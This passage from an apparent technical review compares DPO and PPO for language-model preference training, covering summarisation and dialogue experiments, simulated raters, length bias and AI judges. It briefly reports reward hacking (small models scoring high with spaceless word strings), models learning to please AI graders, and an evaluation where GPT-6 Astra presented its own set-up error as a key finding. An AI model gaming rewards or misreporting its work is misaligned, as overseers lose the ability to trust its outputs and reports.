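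Their counterexample has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the proportions exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. If nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C, DPO raises θ to make A more likely than C, but this also makes B, the best answer, less likely. At θ = 0.5, B's probability has fallen from 33% to 19% and the average reward to 0.88. Maximising the reward directly would lower θ instead, and at θ = −0.5 the average reward would be 1.20.

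A model with billions of parameters is much less constrained than this, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. It does give a reason to care which answers the raters compared. Gopalan and colleagues show that when the policy cannot express the true rewards, DPO fits the closest ones the policy can express, and frequently compared answers count for more in determining which are closest. They propose a variant with extra variables to absorb the mismatch, and it outperformed DPO in their tests with language models.

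In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) also found direct evidence that DPO's implicit reward predicts human choices less accurately than a separate reward model. They trained both on the same 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, in the same order and with the same learning rate. The reward models predicted people's choices on new pairs with 63% accuracy at 1 billion parameters, 67% at 2.8 billion and 69% at 6.9 billion, and DPO's implicit rewards were less accurate at all three sizes. The implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers also tended to fall during training, which the loss allows. Huang and colleagues suspect that DPO has the harder task because a reward model can change its score through one final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to express the same preference.

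### Film reviews, summaries and dialogue

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task that required no judge because an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model even then, to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to make six preference pairs from each set. They then plotted each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model across 22 training runs with different methods and settings.

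DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO was trained with the classifier's true scores instead of a reward model's estimates. This is good evidence that DPO optimises the objective well, but it also raises doubts about the PPO runs. DPO's training data showed only which continuation had scored higher, so PPO with the true scores had more information and the same goal. It should have been able to do at least as well, so its shortfall points to imperfect optimisation.

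The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts, many of which end with the writer's own one-line summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The SFT model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these summaries. OpenAI had earlier collected human preferences between summaries by similar models. GPT-4 then compared each new model's summaries with the original writers' summaries. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token.

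The result for further SFT fits the training data. Models similar to the SFT model had written the preferred summaries, so training on those summaries taught it to write much as it already did. The new information was in the contrast between each preferred summary and the rejected one, which SFT does not use.

The difference between DPO and PPO is much less certain. GPT-4 would have to judge about 1,200 summaries from each model for a gap between 57% and 61% to exceed a 95% margin of error, assuming the two sets of verdicts were independent. DPO's advantage in stability was clearer. Its win rate changed little as the temperature rose to 1, where a model samples each token with the probability it assigns to that token, while PPO's could fall to the level of GPT-J without fine-tuning.

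Without further training, the same models also summarised news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, again at temperature 0. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) reports a similar transfer test, also judged by GPT-4, in which PPO won 8.5% of the time and DPO 6.0%. The win rates differ too much for the two set-ups to have been equivalent, but PPO came out ahead in the second test, so DPO's lead on news did not carry over to other models.

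Dialogue is the closest of the three tasks to general helpfulness. Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, about 170,000 conversations that each end in a preferred and a rejected answer, and tested the models on exchanges with one request and one reply. No suitable SFT model existed, so they fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

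For PPO, the dialogue experiment in the DPO paper used a 6-billion-parameter model that others had trained on the same dataset. The researchers could not find any prompt or temperature at which it did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia before fine-tuning. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling from the SFT model, which they called a rough proxy for PPO. DPO matched or beat this proxy while generating one answer per prompt instead of 128. This is useful evidence that DPO can save compute when generating answers, but the experiment still lacks a working PPO model. Best-of-128 can only select among answers that the SFT model already writes, and a well-trained PPO policy might do better or worse.

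Running SFT before DPO seems to matter on this dataset. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) further trained two newer models that already followed instructions, one from the Qwen family and one from Gemma, on the same data and compared each with the same model without that training. The win rates exclude ties.

| Further training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
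| DPO only | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |

For Qwen, the 95% interval was 42% to 52% with DPO alone and 79% to 85% when SFT came first. Nearly all of that model's improvement therefore came with SFT, and DPO added about 3 points. This is consistent with the Reddit result, where the starting model had already been trained on summaries of the same kind.

### What people made of the summaries

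The human study covered only the Reddit summaries. Its 25 volunteers were Stanford students, recent graduates and visitors, mostly in computer science and other technical subjects. Each judged 25 pairs of summaries, although one finished too late for the analysis. In every pair, one summary came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting.

GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts. Under the simple prompt, it had to choose the summary that better covered the post's most important points. The concise prompt added that a summary should be precise and concise and leave out unimportant details. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the concise prompt because GPT-4 had favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, a length bias that affects many model judges. With both prompts, the summaries appeared in random order, and GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison before choosing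 one. People could declare a tie but did so in only about 1% of cases, and the figures exclude these ties.

| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
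| Agreement, GPT-4 with simple prompt and people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 with concise prompt and people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and was therefore a reasonable substitute for human raters. The agreement figures support this. On DPO's summaries, people agreed with each other 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them slightly more often. The 65% has a margin of error of about 8 points, because only about 125 pairs had two human verdicts.

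The win rates are less reassuring, because the winner depended on the prompt. GPT-4 put DPO slightly behind PPO with the simple prompt and slightly ahead with the concise prompt, as people did. Yet GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often with the simple prompt (70%) than with the concise one (67%). A paper that used only the simple prompt might therefore have reported that PPO was better, with a higher agreement rate to support it.

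The reason lies in the direction of GPT-4's errors, which the published figures are enough to estimate for the DPO comparison:

| Share of comparisons | Simple prompt | Concise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chose DPO, the person chose PPO | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4 chose PPO, the person chose DPO | 20.5% | 18.5% |
| All disagreements | 30% | 33% |

With the simple prompt, more than two thirds of the disagreements went against DPO. The concise prompt produced slightly more disagreements, but they split more evenly and largely cancelled out in the win rate. GPT-4 was also harsher than people on the SFT model and on PPO at temperature 1, so it overrated PPO at temperature 0 with both prompts. Researchers can correct a judge's win rate for such a bias by using a sample of human verdicts.

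Raw agreement is also hard to compare between columns. People preferred PPO at temperature 0 to PPO at temperature 1 in 83% of cases, so a judge that always chose temperature 0 would match them 83% of the time. GPT-4's 85% and 86% are barely higher. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement. Calculated from the rounded figures, kappa in that column is about 0.45 for the simple prompt and 0.40 for the concise one, compared with 0.54 between people. For DPO's summaries, it is about 0.41 and 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.28 between people, so people agreed only loosely with each other when comparing DPO with PPO.

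### How much the human result can bear

DPO won 58% of the 272 human judgments, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 65%. That interval accounts for how often two people agreed on the same pair of summaries, because the team drew only 150 pairs and assigned two people to each. Treating the judgments as independent would narrow it to about 52% to 64%. Neither interval allows for the chance that another group of volunteers would have had different tastes from these 11, who judged 25 pairs each. People probably did prefer DPO's summaries in this study, but the lead could be very small.

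GPT-4's win rates are no more precise. With at most 150 different pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so neither 47% nor 54% is clearly different from an even result. Changing the prompt shifted the balance by only about ten verdicts. Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt for their main summarisation results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. That was sensible, but it means the same human judgments cannot also serve as an independent test of the prompt. No human raters checked GPT-4's verdicts on the dialogue task, where how it judged helpfulness mattered most.

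The raters and the sampling settings limit the result further. The raters were technical students at one university, who may value brevity or precision more than the people who write and read posts on Reddit. The study also sampled DPO's summaries at a temperature of 0.25 and PPO's at 0, so it did not isolate the effect of the training method. The temperature probably mattered little for DPO, whose win rate was stable across temperatures. But when the study compared the PPO model at two temperatures, one setting lost 83% of the comparisons, a much larger difference than any it found between DPO and PPO.

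Researchers also can no longer repeat the judging with the same model. The team used gpt-4-0314, a fixed version of GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as 26 March 2026. Researchers can give the same prompts to a newer model, but that would test a different judge.

The biggest doubt concerns the PPO model, because the human data do not establish that it improved on SFT. People preferred its summaries to the SFT model's in only 57% of 122 comparisons, and the confidence interval, about 48% to 66%, includes 50%. PPO's lead over SFT was much clearer in the InstructGPT experiment, which used different tasks and a much larger model.

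Huang and colleagues' results suggest that PPO could have done much better on the Reddit data. They reproduced OpenAI's earlier summarisation work with Pythia models and documented more than 20 implementation details, such as how to make sure that every summary ends properly before the reward model scores it. GPT-3.5, with a prompt adapted from the DPO paper, preferred the summaries of their best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model to those written by the Reddit posters nearly 80% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues' PPO model, at a similar size, had won 57% of the time. The two studies used different judges and pretrained models, so the gap does not reflect the quality of the PPO training alone. The win rate also rose with the length of the summaries, which may reflect a preference for longer summaries in the judge. But PPO beat SFT among summaries of every length, so length cannot fully explain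 its advantage over SFT.

The same experiments show how easy it was to train a weak PPO model by mistake. In two of Huang and colleagues' training runs, 1-billion-parameter models earned high rewards by writing long strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred these models' summaries to the post authors' less than 20% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues did little to tune DPO either, and said that their results might understate its performance. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, they showed that DPO, a much simpler method, could match the PPO models then available, but not whether it could match PPO at its best. Both Ivison and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, later found that PPO performed better.

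## AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval: simulated raters and the correction for length

The Reddit study checked GPT-4's verdicts against people's on a single task. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran a whole experiment twice, once with people labelling the preference pairs and judging the finished models, and once with language models doing both. If the training methods ranked in the same order both times, researchers could compare methods cheaply with simulated raters and pay people only for a final check.

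### One experiment with two kinds of rater

AlpacaFarm started from the pretrained model LLaMA 7B and the Alpaca dataset of 52,000 instructions with machine-written answers. It used 10,000 examples for SFT, another 10,000 instructions for preference pairs, 20,000 as prompts for PPO and similar methods, and 2,000 for tuning. The SFT model wrote both answers in every preference pair, so the pairs were on-policy when further training began.

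The human raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of 34 candidates, the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with them on more than 70% of a set of test questions, so the human verdicts partly reflect the researchers' taste. Labelling the 10,000 pairs cost $3,000.

AlpacaFarm made 13 simulated raters by giving several OpenAI models different prompts, worked examples and batch sizes, to imitate disagreement between people. It also flipped 25% of the simulated training labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of a single person, but flipped no verdicts when judging the finished models. The simulated raters cost $12 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $300 for people.

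Each finished model answered 805 test instructions from five public collections. The raters compared its answers with those of Davinci003, the OpenAI model that LIMA was also compared with. To check whether these instructions resembled real use, the researchers also had the simulated raters judge answers to 200 requests that visitors had typed into a public demo. The two sets of win rates matched closely, but nearly all the instructions in both sets were simple and needed only one reply.

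### What each method gained

The table shows win rates against Davinci003. The standard errors are between 1.7 and 1.8 points, except for LLaMA without fine-tuning, where they are about 1 point.

| Training | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
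| SFT, then more SFT on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| SFT, then expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT, then best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 46.8% | not measured |
| SFT, then PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

SFT produced most of the improvement. In human ratings, it raised the pretrained model's win rate by 38 points, and PPO added another 11. Using five times as many SFT examples brought no clear gain, and neither did adding examples from the same source in the LIMA experiments.

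Two rows help show whether SFT could match PPO if it learned from the same human judgments, which the InstructGPT experiment left open. Continuing SFT on the answers people had preferred lowered the human win rate from 44.3% to 37.9%. Expert iteration, which samples many answers to new instructions and runs SFT on those the reward model scores highest, reached 45.7%, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Neither way of imitating good answers therefore reproduced PPO's improvement. Rafailov and colleagues had found much the same for summaries, but with GPT-4 as the judge.

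PPO and DPO tied exactly in the simulated version. The difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so either method could have been slightly better. AlpacaFarm has no human ratings of DPO. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may be important, because two methods that learned directly from the pairs did not improve on SFT. DPO's result counts against this, since DPO also learns directly from the pairs and matched PPO. In later experiments with more careful tuning, PPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a successor to AlpacaFarm's test.

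People also rated PPO 4.4 points above best-of-1,024, slightly less than the margin of error, although PPO generates only one answer per prompt.

### How modest agreement can produce a good ranking

The 13 simulated raters matched the majority verdict of three people on 65% of comparisons. Another person matched it on 66%, the best single GPT-4 prompt on 68%, and the paper's basic GPT-4 prompt on 65%. Raters could not declare a tie, so guessing would give 50%, and 65% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.3. Yet the simulated and human rankings of ten systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the orders are identical.

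Averaging explains how both figures can be true. Suppose a judge reverses each human verdict with probability e, regardless of which model wrote which answer. If the human win rate is w, the judge's will be

measured win rate = e + (1 − 2e) · w

With e = 0.35, a human win rate of 60% becomes 53%, 50% stays at 50% and 40% becomes 47%. The models keep their order for any e below 0.5, because random mistakes pull every win rate toward 50% by the same proportion. But a gap of 10 points shrinks to 3, and it takes about 2,100 prompts per model for a 3-point gap to exceed a 95% margin of error.

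Individual people in this study were about as inconsistent as the simulated raters, so random error should have shrunk the gaps in both columns by a similar amount. PPO's lead over SFT was similar in both, at 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people.

Random error cannot explain the rest of the results, however. Six of the ten systems did not learn from the preference labels, so they were the same models in both columns, and any difference in their win rates comes from the judges. Compared with people, the simulated raters scored GPT-4 9.2 points higher (79.0% against 69.8%) and ChatGPT 8.5 points higher. They scored the SFT model trained on 10,000 examples 7.6 points lower and Davinci001, an older OpenAI model, 8.1 points lower. These gaps are several times larger than sampling alone would normally produce, and random mistakes would have pulled GPT-4's win rate towards 50%.

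The rank correlation stayed high despite these errors because the systems' human win rates were so widely spread, from 6.5% to 69.8%. An error of 8 points rarely changes the order of models that far apart, but it can easily change the order of similar ones. People preferred the SFT model trained on 10,000 examples to the one trained on 52,000, while the simulated raters preferred the larger training set, although neither gap is clearly beyond chance. People also rated PPO slightly above ChatGPT, while the simulated raters put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. The correlation for the six methods that the team trained was 0.94, which is what swapping one pair of neighbours gives in a list of six.

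Averaging cannot remove a consistent bias towards one model, as Han and Kim also found. Adding judges does not help if they share the bias, and AlpacaFarm's 13 raters all ran on models from one company. A bias cancels out if it affects both models equally, as a preference for long answers would if both models wrote answers of similar length.

### Reward over-optimisation

PPO and best-of-n both search for answers that the reward model scores highly. At first, people prefer the answers more often as the score rises. Past some point, the score keeps rising but the win rate falls, which is called reward over-optimisation. This happens because the reward model sometimes scores a bad answer too highly, and a harder search is more likely to find such answers.

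Suppose that a reward model scores most answers correctly, between 0 and 3, but gives a 5 to one answer in 500 that is worth 0, because it has a flaw the model cannot detect. Best-of-n sampling picks a flawed answer whenever the batch contains one, which happens about 3% of the time with 16 answers and 87% of the time with 1,024, so the larger batch usually yields a worthless answer. PPO can reach the same kind of answer through many training steps, as Huang and colleagues saw when their small models earned high rewards for strings of words without spaces.

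Dubois and colleagues tracked reward and win rate for PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration under three kinds of label. With human labels and noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose and then fell. With labels from one GPT-4 prompt, it did not fall, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with human labels. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have trained for too long and probably picked the wrong method, even though its labels agreed with people more often than the noisy ones did.

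The team suspected that inconsistent labels were part of the cause. They measured how often one rating differed from the majority of three others by the same kind of rater:

| Rater | Rate of disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated raters | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| 13 simulated raters, with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the margin by which they favour one answer over another. If 70% of labels would have favoured answer A, only 60% do after flipping. Measuring a margin half as large with the same relative precision takes about four times as many pairs, but the number of pairs was fixed at 10,000. The reward model therefore makes larger errors for PPO to exploit. Further tests fit this explanation. Over-optimisation was strongest with both the flipped labels and the 13 different raters, and it also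 seemed to appear with flipped labels alone.

Labels that imitate people well are not the best ones for training a model. The team had people judge PPO models trained on each kind of label:

| Model | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 43% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | 55% |

The simulated raters scored PPO trained on noisy simulated labels 10 points above SFT, but human raters saw no gain. This is consistent with the 0.98 correlation, which compares methods after the team had retrained them on human labels. The correlation supports using simulation to choose a method, but it gives much less reason to trust the simulated score of a particular model, especially one trained on labels from the same raters that judge it. Some settings also did not carry over from simulated to human labels.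 The useful range of β, the weight of the KL penalty, changed because the reward model's scores were on a different scale.

### The length correction in AlpacaEval

AlpacaFarm's test developed into AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard with the same number of instructions. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo answers each instruction as the baseline and also judges its answer against the tested model's. It compares the two answers in random order, to offset position bias, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

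AlpacaFarm did not correct for length, because people in its data also preferred longer answers. The lack of a correction became a problem on a public leaderboard, where developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easy this was by testing models with their usual prompts, with a request to be as concise as possible, and with a request for as much detail as possible.

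| Model | Win rate: concise, standard, detailed | Length-controlled win rate: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate by 41 points, far more than the roughly 2 points a new training method typically gains.

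The correction asks what the win rate would be if the model and its opponent had written answers of equal length. It uses a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction from three terms:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The subscript m stands for the model and b for the baseline. The first term is the model's overall advantage. In the second, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across the instructions, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values let that difficulty affect each model differently.

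After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero for every instruction, leave the other two terms as fitted and average the resulting probabilities. Suppose the model's advantage is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the predicted chance of a win is σ(0.21) = 55%. Without the length term, the chance is σ(−0.4) = 40%, so the model is favoured only because its answer is longer.

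The team estimates the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, and the remaining numbers separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore does not change the old scores, and each model's φ depends on whether that model does better on the instructions where its own answers are comparatively long.

A developer could game such a formula by cutting a model's poor answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, a naive correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the figure to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the uncorrected rate.

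On 38 models that were also in Chatbot Arena, the correction raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. A resampling test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive. The changes in the ranking make sense, though, since an older GPT-4 version with short answers rose 20 places, while an open model trained with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell 8.

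Arena visitors may also favour longer answers. If they do, the correction can bring GPT-4's ranking closer to theirs even though only theirs still contains a length effect. This is probably because GPT-4's length bias was stronger than people's, or because developers had exploited it more. Neither explanation means that length should have no effect. An answer may be longer because it contains more useful information, and the regression cannot distinguish that from padding. If a model writes long answers exactly where it has most to contribute, φ will include some of its real advantage. Dubois and colleagues describe comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption, and they tested it only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions.

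As in AlpacaFarm, the models varied widely, so a correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence of how well AlpacaEval ranks similar models. Even when corrected for length, it ranks them poorly.

### How much of the gain from PPO and DPO was length

The SFT model in AlpacaFarm wrote answers averaging 278 characters. Best-of-16 roughly doubled this to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. (The paper gives the PPO figure in tokens, apparently by mistake, since its models could write at most 300 tokens.) Human and simulated raters both preferred longer answers, so length may explain part of PPO's rise in win rate from 44% to 55%, even though people did the judging.

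Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *A Long Way to Go*. They studied PPO on three kinds of task, including dialogue and answering questions from web pages, and found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward. When they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, PPO still reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT models. They traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned the preference for length from the training pairs.

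This is strong evidence that a win over an SFT model is a poor measure of whether PPO has learned finer distinctions between answers. It is weaker evidence that the gain was not real, because SFT answers can be too short. In one AlpacaFarm example, a user asks for the five most common causes of stress. The SFT model lists work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. The PPO model explains each cause in a sentence or two, which many users would find more helpful. Length also did not explain all of PPO's gain in Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiments.

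DPO's implicit reward can favour length, even though DPO trains no separate reward model. This reward is proportional to log(π / π_ref), which is a sum over the answer's tokens. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the sum rises by about 1 for an answer of 100 tokens and by about 3 for one of 300, so the same change per token affects the loss more when the answer is long. If the chosen answers are usually the longer ones, DPO can lower its loss by making the policy wordier in general.

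Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO exploited length heavily, in summaries as well as dialogue. Their remedy subtracts a charge of α for each token from the reward in the objective that PPO and DPO share. Repeating the derivation from the previous section with this charge gives

loss = − log σ( implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

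Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The length term is 1, so before any training the formula predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer. The pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so the policy learns less from it. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Pairs in which the rater preferred the shorter answer therefore have the most influence.

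With this change, Park and colleagues could limit length and keep improvements in quality. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar result for another variant of DPO, whose answers were 10–40% shorter than those of existing methods and scored better. If shorter answers can score higher, some of the length that ordinary DPO adds is padding. The share of DPO's gain that comes from length depends on the judge and on how strongly length and preference correlate in the training pairs, so neither result gives a general figure for it. Some newer judges show only a small length effect.

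### Judges that favour their own text

A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. Dubois and colleagues noticed this in AlpacaFarm's simulated raters. In later work on AlpacaEval, they had three models judge a small set of systems that included the judges themselves. They measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo and corrected them for length.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | Claude's lead over Mistral |
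|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 7.7 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 15.1 points |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 2.0 points |

All three judges ranked the five systems in the same order, and Mistral Large placed two competitors above itself. The researchers concluded that self-preference existed but was often smaller than the differences between models. This is reassuring for a leaderboard of very different systems, but less so for comparing training methods. Claude's lead was 7 points larger with Claude as the judge than with GPT-4 Turbo, and 6 points smaller with Mistral Large. Either shift would hide a typical difference between PPO and DPO.

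*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge also favoured models trained on text the judge had written. The bias was larger when the trained model was small, and it varied with the type of question. It was especially hard to detect on subjective questions, which have no correct answer to check the judge's choice against.

Developers now take most SFT answers from strong language models, so an AI judge will often rate models trained on its own answers. If an SFT model and a PPO model both learned from GPT-4's answers, a GPT-4 judge may favour both, and some of the bias will cancel. If only one did, its win rate may partly measure how well it imitates GPT-4. Using a judge from an unrelated model family is the obvious precaution, but researchers do not always know which models generated the training data.

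More capable judges do not seem to solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Training a model against AI graders may also teach it to please them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, but that may not be what the user wanted.

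The research group Epoch AI has compared recent models with its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which the models had to meet Epoch's standards for its employees. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, instead of a mistake in its own set-up. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models also fell short of those standards.

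## Tuned PPO against DPO on the same data

The first DPO experiments may have used a weak PPO model, so PPO's narrow loss was little evidence that DPO is the better method. Two studies from 2024 tested PPO more fairly. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues looked for settings that make PPO work, then compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. Ivison and colleagues trained one model with both methods on five preference datasets. PPO did better in both studies, but only slightly better on general helpfulness. Most of the models belong to the Llama 2 generation, which is weak by 2026 standards. Neither study relied on human raters for its main comparison, although Xu and colleagues added a human check in an appendix.

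### GPT-4's verdicts on dialogue and the human check

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which the DPO paper also used. They drew 100 test questions at random and used the DPO paper's prompt to ask GPT-4 which of two answers was more helpful. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the result was a tie unless it picked the same answer both times. Iterated DPO, in the second row, repeats DPO on new answers from the model.

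| Comparison | First model wins | Tie | Second model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO against iterated DPO | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| PPO against SFT | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| DPO against SFT | 53 | 31 | 16 |

PPO and DPO both clearly beat SFT, but which of the two is better is much less certain. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of its comparisons with DPO, whereas DPO won 58% against PPO in the DPO paper's human study. PPO's 58% rests on only 72 verdicts, and its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 70%. GPT-4 also judged only helpfulness, while the training labels rewarded harmlessness as well, so a model could lose a comparison by sensibly refusing a dangerous request.

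In the human check, four people rated each pair. PPO won 45 comparisons, DPO won 29 and 26 were ties, so PPO won 61% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 38 and lost 33. If the first result covers 100 questions, as GPT-4's did, the interval around the 61% is about 50% to 72%. The human raters favored PPO slightly more strongly than GPT-4 did, but this sample is also too small to establish that PPO is ahead.

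GPT-4 matched the human verdict on 60% of the PPO and DPO pairs. If that figure counts a tie as a third verdict, chance would produce about 35% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.39. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the four human raters agreed with one another, so GPT-4's disagreements with them could reflect its mistakes or questions on which people also differ.

A reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which was not used in training, showed a wider gap. Its average score was 0.532 for SFT, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterated DPO and 0.718 for PPO. PPO's gain over SFT was more than twice DPO's. These scores may overstate PPO's gain, though, because PPO trains a policy to maximize one reward model's score, and two reward models can give high scores to the same kinds of responses.

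### Three settings that made PPO work

Xu and colleagues added their three recommended settings for PPO one at a time.

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, advantages of 12, 10, 8 and 6 become 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The size of an update then doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. In the programming tasks, the reward was 10 for a correct program and 0 for any other.

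Larger batches make each update less noisy. Increasing the batch size from 64 answers to 512 reduces the random error in the average gradient by a factor of about 2.8.

The last setting updates the reference model during training by shifting its parameters slightly towards the policy's after each policy update, using an exponential moving average. With a frozen reference model, the KL penalty grows as the policy improves and eventually limits further improvement. Updating the reference model reduces this effect, but the penalty then no longer limits the policy's total distance from the SFT model.

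The table shows the effect on dialogue, scored by the OpenAssistant reward model, and on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The APPS figures are the share of problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved with at least one of five programs.

| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
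| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On programming, basic PPO made the model much worse, but PPO with the three settings improved it. On dialogue, the settings made little difference. Basic PPO already scored 0.706, far above DPO's 0.611, so the settings cannot explain why PPO did better here than in the DPO paper.

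The KL penalty had a larger effect on dialogue. When Xu and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.2, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.629, which removed most of its lead over DPO. DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 for β values from 0.05 to 0.2. But Ivison and colleagues found that DPO worked best at 0.01, well below that range. A lower β might therefore have improved DPO further, beyond the gain Xu and colleagues found by varying its batch size.

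### Safety data and programming

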